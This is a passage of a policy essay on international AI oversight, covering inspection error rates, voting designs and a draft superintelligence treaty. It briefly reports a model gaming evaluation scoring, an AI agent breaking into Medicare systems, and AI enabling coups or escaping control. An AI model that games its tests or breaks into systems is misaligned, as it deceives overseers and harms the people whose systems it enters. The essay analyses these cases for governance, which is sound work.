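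The quality of the test is a harder problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that people who test an AI model's abilities must be as capable as the model, whereas nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without matching the abilities of what they inspect. This is too strong as a general rule, because a tester who cannot break into a secure computer can still see whether a model has done it. But the argument works for tasks whose results are hard to judge, such as designing a new virus, which nobody could safely build to see if the design works. If a model fails such a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions.

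Inspectors can also find evidence of nuclear work in dust, sometimes years after the work has ended, but a deleted model leaves no such residue. If nobody kept a copy, inspectors would have to rely on logs, electricity records and people's memories.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress the limits of the IAEA model. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, companies lead the development of AI, the technology changes faster than institutions do, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has made governments agree on the danger.

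The objection about software is weak as long as training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. It becomes much stronger once the model exists, because inspectors cannot recover copies that have been published by the developer or stolen.

The two agencies would also focus on different countries. Full nuclear safeguards apply to countries that have promised not to own nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and keep their weapons programmes closed. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, since most frontier developers work there, so its main task would be inspecting countries where the IAEA does little inspection.

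An AI inspectorate would also have less to offer the countries it inspects. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections as part of a bargain. They got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. China might accept some inspections in return for better chips, but the United States can already buy them.

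Defenders of the analogy reply that the IAEA also began with limited powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the agency's first rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It later gained much wider powers. An AI agency could begin with the largest data centres. But it might not have decades to grow, and if dangerous models need fewer chips each year, it would have to add smaller sites to keep covering the same risks.

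Hatz thinks nuclear history is useful even where the technologies differ, partly because of its failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China would probably see an inspection scheme the same way if the scheme preserved the present gap between Chinese and American AI.

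### When most accusations are wrong

Even with good access and instruments, an inspectorate will sometimes accuse an honest developer, a possibility the Careful/Fast game left out. Suppose it monitors 100 data centres, and developers are cheating at two of them. Its inspections detect 90% of the cheating and wrongly flag 5% of the compliant sites.

| | Sites | Average flags after one check | Average flags after two independent checks |
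|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| Honest | 98 | 4.9 | 0.245 |
| **Share of flags that are wrong** | | **73%** | **13%** |

After one check, about 73% of the flags (4.9 of 6.7) are wrong. The inspection is fairly accurate, but honest sites outnumber cheats 49 to 1, so a small error rate among honest sites produces more flags than a high detection rate among cheats.

A second check on the flagged sites, with the same error rates, reduces the share of accusations that are wrong to about 13%. But if the agency accuses only sites that fail both checks, it catches 81% of cheats instead of 90%.

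The two checks also have to be independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the other. An unusual weather simulation might draw power in the same pattern as AI training, and if one power meter flagged it, a second would too. If half of the wrongly flagged sites also failed the second check, about 60% of the remaining accusations would be wrong. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence.

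The real error rates are unknown. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Even if everyone accepted the rates, governments could disagree about how common cheating is. If 20 of the 100 sites cheat, one check produces 18 correct flags and 4 wrong ones, so only 18% of accusations are wrong. A government that deeply distrusts its rival may assume a cheating rate like this, while the rival insists that almost nobody cheats. They can then read the same report and accept the same error rates, yet disagree about whether the accused site is guilty.

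Secrecy makes the disagreement harder to resolve. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as showing one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make this possible. But if a secure chip reports only "pass" or "fail", other governments see the result without the evidence behind it. The accused government can claim that the program was faulty or that the manufacturer tampered with the chip. If the manufacturer is American and the accused developer is Chinese, many people will take the second claim seriously.

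Missing evidence also causes trouble, as it did in Iraq. A gap in a developer's logs could mean that someone erased a secret training run or that a disk failed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear findings in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely or demanding more intrusive checks, and only later seeking a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. Given the error rates in the example, this is much safer than treating the first flag as proof.

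### Disputes over where to draw the line

Inspectors also need a rule to check, and AI has no generally accepted equivalent of the "significant quantity" used for nuclear material. Many proposals use the number of calculations needed to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four proposals with strict limits set them between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations. That is a thousandfold difference, so a model well within one proposal's limit could far exceed another's. Any fixed limit also becomes less useful as algorithms improve.

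A capability threshold avoids this problem by measuring what the model can do. One possible measure is the time horizon used by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long tasks take skilled people and then has a model try them. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. If a model completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and very few of the day-long ones, its horizon is two hours, even if the model itself needs only a few minutes to do a two-hour task.

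In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR called none of the figures robust.

Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. An evaluator could reasonably count this as a failure, but the score would then be too low if the model could have done the task without cheating. Leaving out those attempts removes evidence, perhaps from the hardest tasks. Counting them as successes exaggerates the model's skill at the intended work, though a government worried about hacking might care most about the model's ability to find such flaws.

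If a treaty required special inspections above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt on one figure and covered on the other two. Its developer and a rival government could both cite METR. Before a treaty used the measure, its members would have to settle at least these questions:

- which tasks to use, and how to keep developers from training their models on them
- whether the model must succeed half the time or more often
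- what counts as cheating, and how to score it
- which tools and how much computing the model gets during the test
- what happens if the margin of error includes the threshold

They would also have to decide whether the time horizon measures the right thing. A model that can do a month's programming might be poor at biology, while one with a much shorter horizon might give a terrorist the one piece of advice he needs. Baker and colleagues accept that turning a policy goal into a measurable rule is still an unsolved problem. An inspector might be able to prove that a developer followed the rule without showing that the rule made anyone safer.

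### Aviation, climate science and physics

Hatz found that several researchers would combine features of different institutions rather than copy the IAEA. Three of the institutions usually suggested as models have quite different functions.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for flying and audits how governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but a country can refuse to admit airlines from places with poor supervision. That threat works because an airline has to land in a country to serve it. An AI company can serve customers abroad over the internet, so their government cannot refuse it entry in the same way. The government can block a website or fine a local subsidiary, but neither would stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

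The IPCC takes roughly five to seven years to complete each full assessment of climate research. That would be far too slow for AI, but a panel can publish more often, as the UN's AI panel is supposed to. A more serious obstacle is that much of the important evidence about a frontier model is on its developer's servers, whereas scientists in many countries can measure air and ocean temperatures themselves. A panel that reviewed only published work would rely on what the companies had chosen to release.

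The founding convention of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A joint AI laboratory would find it hard to be as open, because a frontier model could be useful to companies and armies as soon as it was finished. Members might want to keep the model from outsiders, and might also worry that one of them would take a copy for itself. A laboratory that worked only on safety could publish more, though some methods that make a model more reliable would also make it more useful to an army.

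## Who would control the body, and could it become too powerful?

A body that could stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model would have power over the two strongest countries in AI, and so would whoever controlled the body. Critics can argue that a body too weak to restrain these countries would do little about the greatest danger, while one strong enough to restrain them could become dangerous itself or come under the control of a government or company.

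### Power to block and power to build

The dilemma is avoidable because some powers are large enough to restrain a government but not to dominate one. Many banks keep valuables in boxes that need two keys, one held by the customer and the other by a clerk. The clerk can keep the customer out by refusing to turn her key, but she can't open the box alone. Similarly, an agency whose permission developers needed for large training runs could stop a run but would not get the model.

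An agency that can only block training runs could still do serious harm. If it held up Chinese runs over faults that it overlooked in American ones, it could decide which country won the AI race. But if it became corrupt, it could only hold developers back, whereas a corrupt agency that built its own frontier models could use those models itself.

| What the body does | What it needs | Worst likely abuse |
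|---|---|---|
| Assesses the science | Readers' trust | Slanted reports |
| Inspects developers | Access to sites and records | Spying, or accusing only one side |
| Controls chip supplies | Agreement of the few chip-making countries | Starving a disfavoured country of computing |
| Builds the only frontier models | A ban on all other developers | Domination of every country, including its own members |

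A weak body can also be more useful than the dilemma suggests. A reporting deadline would have helped Australia even if nobody could have forced OpenAI to stop training. Inspectors who can only publish their findings may still deter two rivals from breaking the rules if each is ready to retaliate. The dilemma is hardest to escape when a powerful government is determined to break the rules whatever its rivals do, or when the body builds frontier AI itself.

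### Kant's soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant described the danger of a single world power in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wanted to end war and thought reason pointed towards a republic of all nations. Since states would not accept one, he proposed a league of free states that would protect each member's freedom without forcing laws on any. He preferred separate states, even with the risk of war, to one power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

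AI could make the despotism more likely and its collapse less likely. A monarch in 1795 depended on thousands of distant officials, who might be slow, corrupt or disloyal. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation anyone seizing power has always needed. They focused mainly on small groups inside a company or a national government, but the staff or directors of an international project could have the same opportunity. A despot with obedient AI systems might hold a large empire together for much longer than Kant expected.

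Kant's warning also applies to individual countries. He described a power that outgrows its neighbours and absorbs them, and a country that won the AI race would fit that description better than an inspectorate would. Supporters of an international body could reply that a league whose members keep each other from getting too far ahead is close to what he wanted, though he would have objected if it could compel its members to obey.

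### One project with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The fear of concentrated power applies most directly to this plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The consortium's member states would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, but narrow AI, such as a program that only reads X-rays, would stay legal.

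Hausenloy and colleagues propose several safeguards. The consortium would focus on safety and have very strong security, its member states would support it collectively, and the signatories would share the benefits equitably. The proposal does not address whether governments could agree to the moratorium.

An invented example shows why someone might want a monopoly. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophic accident, the chance that at least one will is about 9.6%. With a single developer it is 2%, and perhaps less, because that developer has nobody to race against. But a faction might seize the single project and use it to dominate everyone else. If a seizure would be as bad as an accident, the monopoly is safer as long as the yearly chance of a seizure is below about 7.8%. If a seizure would be ten times as bad, because no rival would be left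 to resist it, the limit falls to about 0.8%. Nobody knows the real figures, so people who agree on the logic can still reasonably disagree about whether a monopoly is safer.

The safeguards protect against accidents and theft better than against a takeover by insiders. Strong security against thieves also helps the people in charge keep everyone else out. Collective support restrains the directors only if the members can see what the directors are doing and remove them. The laboratory also has to be in some country, whose army could probably seize it within hours. The other members could protest, but if they had obeyed the moratorium, they would have no frontier AI of their own.

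A country that is outvoted in an ordinary organisation can leave and carry on as before, but leaving a body with a monopoly on advanced AI would mean giving up the technology. Countries that had not signed would be worse off than outvoted members, since they would be subject to the ban without a claim to the benefits.

Giving an international consortium a monopoly on advanced AI would not solve the problem of controlling the systems it builds. If engineers do not know how to keep an AI model from escaping human control, the model is about as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a private one. The consortium would have more time to find out how, but that would help only if its members resisted pressure to produce the benefits they had promised each other.

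The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, talent and data, and argues that they could then build competitive frontier models. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's computing capacity for AI, China 15% and the EU 5%. Mid-sized economies risk coercion if they depend on foreign AI and risk falling behind if they avoid it. Pooling resources would spread power more widely, but it would also add another developer to the race, so it makes sense mainly for someone who fears domination more than accidents.

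### Power is already concentrated

Supporters of an international body can answer that power would be unevenly spread without one too. António Guterres made this case in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he said AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He said power had once moved between countries but was now moving from states to a few companies and individuals, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War were not equipped for this. He added that two countries and a limited number of companies held most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons.

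Guterres's description agrees with the estimates of computing capacity, so without an international body, a great deal of power would stay in a few hands. But a new body wouldn't necessarily spread that power. If Washington and Beijing controlled it, they could use it to keep other countries from catching up. At present the two governments also limit each other to some extent, and a customer whom one AI company turns away can usually go to another. A monopoly would remove both protections. Guterres's argument is therefore a much stronger case for a body that restrains the companies than for one that takes over their work. He also had the UN to defend, and told the summit that only it had the legitimacy to lead.

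When asked, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of the sale. This remedy would not need a powerful body, and it would give a small buyer some control over a large seller if the seller accepted the condition. It would not have prevented the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI was running that agent itself.

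cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a blunter objection from Matthias Spielkamp, the head of the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch. He thinks politicians are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that a global treaty would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. The EU and the United States could already use existing laws, he says, and the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon change their behaviour. That may be right where prosecutors are willing to act. It offers less to a country like Barbados, which has to hope that prosecutors elsewhere will care about a hacked Barbadian bank.

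### Seats and votes

The leading powers would fight hardest over how the body votes. The UN General Assembly gives each country one vote. Under the same rule in an AI body with 40 members, the United States and China together would have 5% of the votes. The other 38 members could order them to stop work that none of the 38 was doing, so neither country would be likely to join.

Members could instead weight votes by computing capacity, since the countries with the most chips have the most to lose from a restriction. Using the Paris Peace Forum's estimates, and leaving the last 5% to everyone outside the United States, China and the EU, the result depends on how large a majority a decision needs:

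- With a simple majority, the United States could pass anything alone.
- With a requirement of 80%, it would need a partner, but it could choose the EU and ignore China.
- With any requirement above 85%, it would also need China, because all the other members together have only 85%.

China would probably insist that decisions need more than 85% of the votes, which would give both China and the United States a veto. The body could not then act against either country without that country's consent, so it would be weak whatever powers the treaty gave it. The United States has a similar veto at the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85% of the votes and it holds more than 15%.

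A veto matters more for findings than for new rules. Blocking a new rule would leave the old rules in force, but an accused government that could block findings could suppress the evidence against it.

Poorer countries have often been absent from international talks on AI governance. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's expert High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven prominent governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. He had also warned that month that a third of humanity was still offline and that computing power, expertise and investment remained concentrated in a few countries and companies (UN News, 2026).

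Leaving countries out of the body is unfair to them and can make the rules worse for everyone. AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a brief by the UN's scientific panel reported by allAfrica. Officials who tested a model only in English and Chinese might approve one that gave dangerous answers in Barbados. A seat on the body does not fix this unless the country also has people who can run the tests. The Call for Control recognises the problem and asks for wider access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

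### Capture by the companies

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that this is the normal result, because a rule usually matters much more to each company than to each member of the public. If a weaker testing standard saves five AI companies $200 million each and costs a billion people $2 each, the public loses twice as much as the companies gain. Yet each company has a good reason to send lawyers to every meeting, while a person who would lose $2 has little reason to attend.

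AI companies would have further advantages. They own most of the evidence about their models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. They could also influence inspectors without bribing them. An inspector on a civil servant's salary may hope for a job with the developer she is inspecting, or she may have learned from former colleagues there what counts as a reasonable risk.

An international body might be easier to capture than a national one because its officials are further from voters and journalists. But it might be harder, since a company with influence in Washington may have little in Beijing or Nairobi. That protection disappears if the companies all want the same thing. American and Chinese developers, for example, might disagree about export controls but both prefer tests that are cheap and easy to pass.

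Governments can also capture an international body. American intelligence services used the inspections in Iraq for their own purposes without needing to control the inspectorate.

### The vote on the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI can only publish assessments, yet governments were arguing about it before it had published any. The Secretary-General recommended 40 experts for terms beginning on 12 February 2026. The United States demanded a recorded vote, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

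The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so her objection is weak as a description of its powers, but it makes more sense as a prediction of its influence. An official report that a certain kind of model is dangerous could lead other governments to restrict American products.

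Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in running a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Somebody could investigate this specific claim, unlike the American objection, which is a disagreement about what the UN is for.

China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Britain urged the panel's experts to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling their own disagreements. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

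This panel did create new disputes, as the objection to third parties predicts, but they did little harm. Governments made speeches and voted, and the Assembly appointed the experts the same day. The United States did not reject all UN oversight. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, without a vote, to the unit that inspects the UN's own agencies. American opposition could do more harm if it discouraged American companies from giving the panel evidence that only they have.

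### Rival bodies and forum shopping

Governments that dislike one body can turn to another that is more likely to give them the answer they want, a practice called forum shopping. In the 1980s, rich countries wanted stronger international protection for patents and copyrights, but developing countries resisted this at the UN agency for intellectual property. The rich countries took the subject to trade talks instead, where they could offer access to their markets in return, and they got much of what they wanted when the WTO was founded.

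Governments can already shop for a forum on AI. The UN has its panel and Dialogue, China has WAICO, and the leaders behind the Call for Control want a new institution. Even the Call's two founders preferred different forums. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, favored a body like the IAEA within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject it merely for being under the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because he considered them more focused. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* relays both remarks from Politico. Forum shopping might help here by finding a place where Washington would agree to talk.

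None of these bodies has binding rules for developers, so their standards cannot conflict much yet. If they adopted such rules, a country in two of them could face conflicting rules. Kenya, for example, signed the Call and has joined WAICO. Suppose the body proposed in the Call required companies to report a break-in within three days, and WAICO allowed thirty. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a Kenyan hospital's computer systems, Kenya would expect a report within three days, but the company could cite the thirty-day rule, which Kenya had also accepted.

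Bodies may also loosen their rules to compete for members. Large markets can counter this pressure. Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. A developer that wanted European customers would then have a reason to meet the stricter standard.

Kazakhstan has joined more of these groups than almost any other country. It signed the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control, and in June 2026 it signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and supply chain security. As of October, it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Kazakhstan needs technology from both the United States and China. Its two national supercomputers run on American chips, and the first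 was delayed while the country waited for a US export licence. China supplies other parts of its AI industry.

Kazakhstan also wants influence. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said that countries now compete for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules", and Kazakhstan offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). Kazakhstan is hedging rather than forum shopping, since it has not used one body to escape another's rules. If the bodies' rules conflicted, it might have to follow the ones attached to the chips it needed most.

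### One central body or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared these arrangements in "Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" (2020), using the history of other international institutions. They found that a central body has more political influence and is more efficient, because governments don't have to pay for many secretariats or attend many sets of meetings. This efficiency matters most to small countries. If following one body properly takes 60 working days a year, following ten takes 600, or full-time work for nearly three officials. The United States can easily spare them, but a small country may not have three officials who work on AI.

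But Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned that a central body may be slow, adapt badly and fail all at once. It also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules deter countries from joining. They thought the effect on forum shopping would depend on the body's design, and that separate bodies can sometimes coordinate themselves. They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that being locked into a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies. They expected governance to stay fragmented for the time being and recommended monitoring whether the separate bodies coordinated themselves.

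The collapse of the WTO's Appellate Body supports the warning about brittleness. Some governments can still appeal because they were free to create a second forum, but the United States, which disabled the Appellate Body by blocking appointments, has not joined the new forum.

The expectation of fragmentation has also proved right so far. In 2024 the UN's advisory body decided against recommending an international AI agency and proposed lighter institutions to connect existing efforts, including the scientific panel and the Dialogue. This does not refute the case for a central body, because the advisory body left open a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce, if the risks grew. The leaders who signed the Call evidently think AI has become more dangerous since 2024.

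The choice between one body and several need not be the same for every job. Several groups of scientists can assess the same model, and their disagreements may expose mistakes. A chip registry, however, works badly when it is split. If one registry covers the American bloc and another covers WAICO's members, a smuggler can move a chip between the two blocs, and each registry's staff may assume the other has counted it.

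## Which rules limit the disputes that a third party creates?

Governments will argue with international AI bodies whether they set up one or several. A founding treaty can make these disputes fewer and shorter by specifying who may complain, who votes, how long the accused has to answer, and what happens if the voters cannot agree.

### A draft treaty with a council of two

The most detailed proposal for AI is the fifteen-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American organisation that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and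 colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

Nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so the draft limits the number of calculations used in training. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A developer needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared building that inspectors can monitor.

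The treaty would create two bodies. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners use them, and decide which research the treaty forbids. The Executive Council would approve inspections, decide whether a member has broken the treaty, and appoint the technical body's director-general. At first the Council would have only two members, the United States and China. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed on them, so the treaty's other members would have no vote on them.

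Article XI of the draft treaty sets out how members settle disputes. Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which include hacking a data centre, seizing its chips or bombing it. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty may take such action if it is necessary and proportionate. The member should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

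### One accusation, step by step

Suppose Ruritania, an ordinary member, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The technical body has exempted medical models from the limit, and Ruritania describes its model as a tool for designing drugs. But an engineer tells neighbouring Freedonia that the model also writes software and plans long projects. Freedonia accuses Ruritania of a forbidden training run, but Ruritania says the research is permitted.

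| Step | What the draft provides | New dispute that could start |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Freedonia notifies Ruritania, the director-general and the Council. Ruritania has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. | Freedonia rejects the explanation (evidence) |
| Evidence | The technical body compiles records, members share intelligence, and the United States and China each make their own checks. | Ruritania objects to secret evidence that it cannot answer (evidence) |
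| Inspection | If the Council agrees to one, Ruritania has 24 hours to admit inspectors whom both it and Freedonia have approved. | Ruritania turns down an inspector as hostile (bias) |
| Classification | The technical body interprets which research is allowed. The director-general can change the boundary at once, for 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. | Ruritania complains that the rule changed after its run began (overreach) |
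| Decision | The United States and China must agree that Ruritania broke the treaty. | Freedonia suspects one of them of protecting an ally (bias) |
| Orders | The Council can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. | Ruritania keeps its chips (refusal to comply) |
| Appeal | The draft names no court of appeal. Ruritania can file a complaint of its own, which goes to the same Council. | Ruritania denies that the Council may judge itself (jurisdiction) |

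Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because they prevent arguments over vague wording. They cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a numerical limit does not settle this case, because both sides agree that Ruritania exceeded it and disagree about the exemption, which depends on whether the model advances "general cognitive capabilities". The drafters could narrow this dispute by having the technical body classify each project before training starts. That classification would protect the developer unless the developer had misdescribed the project.

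The lack of an appeal is easier to defend than it seems, because someone has to make the final decision. But the Council would decide both the facts and the punishment, and it could be wrong about either. A small panel with no ties to the case could review one narrow question, such as whether the inspectors followed the agreed procedure, without reopening the rest of the case.

Article XII is a bigger problem, because in an emergency it would let Freedonia attack Ruritania's data centre without waiting for any of these steps. The Council would review the attack afterwards. Another clause makes an attack more likely, because a developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. If the exemption turned out not to cover Ruritania's drug model, Freedonia could cite that presumption as grounds for an attack, though it would still have to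 show that the attack was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but admit that no treaty can force them to wait.

If Freedonia accused China instead of Ruritania, China could block both the inspection and the verdict, because the draft does not exclude an accused government from voting. The body would therefore be strong against most countries but weak against the two that matter most, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because neither power would join without that control, and they rely on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other. The arrangement may be realistic, but the two governments would have to negotiate any dispute between them.

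### Making an inspection hard to stop

The rules on chemical weapons favour the accuser. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand an inspection, called a challenge inspection, anywhere in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries it out. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all Council members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused may not vote.

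The OPCW's council has 41 members, so 31 would have to object to stop an inspection. The inspection goes ahead if 11 governments support it or fail to vote. In the AI draft, either of the Council's two members can stop an inspection by doing nothing. The drafters would have to enlarge the Council before copying the rule that excludes the disputants, because otherwise nobody would be left to vote if the United States accused China.

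Other parts of Article IX deal with overreach and bias. The accused government can shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The accuser may send an observer, and the final report records any refusal to admit the observer. Afterwards the council considers whether the accused broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

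These rules are sensible but untested. No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In that time, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but did not ask for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

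One reason may be that an accuser has more to lose than the rules suggest. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that inspectors will find proof. It values proof at 10 and the embarrassment of an inspection that finds nothing at −8. Its expected result is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8, so it does not ask for an inspection, even though a 40% chance of a secret weapons programme is alarming. A fine for mistaken requests would make it even less willing to ask, so the fine should apply only to requests made in bad faith.

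Only governments, not the OPCW's staff, can start an investigation, as the OPCW (2025) reminded its members that October. Governments have instead used gentler procedures, asking for special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and several other countries. An AI treaty should therefore not depend on accusations alone. The AI draft avoids this because inspectors would monitor declared data centres all the time, without anyone having to accuse the owner first. Only hidden sites would need a challenge inspection.

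### Separating experts from judges

Syria is also the best test of separating scientific findings from political decisions. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW identified who was responsible for chemical attacks there until 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council. The next year, the OPCW's members voted to set up their own team, which in April 2020 attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force. Russia denounced the team's report, according to FDD (2021), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Syria.

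The experts had concluded only that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian forces were responsible. The OPCW's council then voted to condemn Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions (Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes both stages). Important decisions need a two-thirds majority (NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*), which is 28 of the council's 41 votes, so this one passed with one vote more than it needed. Under a consensus rule like the one in the AI draft, any of the three opponents could have stopped it.

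The separation did not persuade Russia, but it left a record of the evidence that a hostile vote could not have changed. The experts would be less secure under the AI draft, because the Council could recall the director-general at any time and he would need its support for a second four-year term. That could influence how he reported on an American or Chinese laboratory. A single, longer term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would protect him better.

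Fixed terms for ordinary staff have a different drawback, because they force out people with rare skills. The OPCW generally limits inspectors to seven years, which keeps them from staying for life. In November 2024 its members let it rehire former inspectors, and it reported a noticeable improvement in its work. AI inspectors would be even harder to replace, since companies could offer them much higher salaries.

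### Rulings, consent and the right to leave

Under World Trade Organization rules, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, so the losing country can't veto it alone. But appointing judges still required consensus, which let the United States shut down the Appellate Body by blocking appointments. A treaty that removes the veto over rulings should also remove it over appointments. It could let each judge stay until members agree on a successor, although members might then object to judges staying indefinitely.

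Letting governments choose whether to accept a court's jurisdiction, as the ICJ does, makes joining safer for them, and a government that has agreed to a procedure has less excuse to reject the result. But governments can still disagree about what they agreed to, as China and the Philippines did over the South China Sea.

Expiry dates let members drop a rule that no longer makes sense without proving that anyone abused it. They work best for emergency powers. In the AI draft, the director-general's urgent changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, so he can act quickly without making permanent law. But the article doesn't stop him from issuing a similar change on the thirty-first day, and the drafters should fix this. Expiry dates are riskier for investigations, because one powerful government can end an investigation by refusing to renew it, as Russia did.

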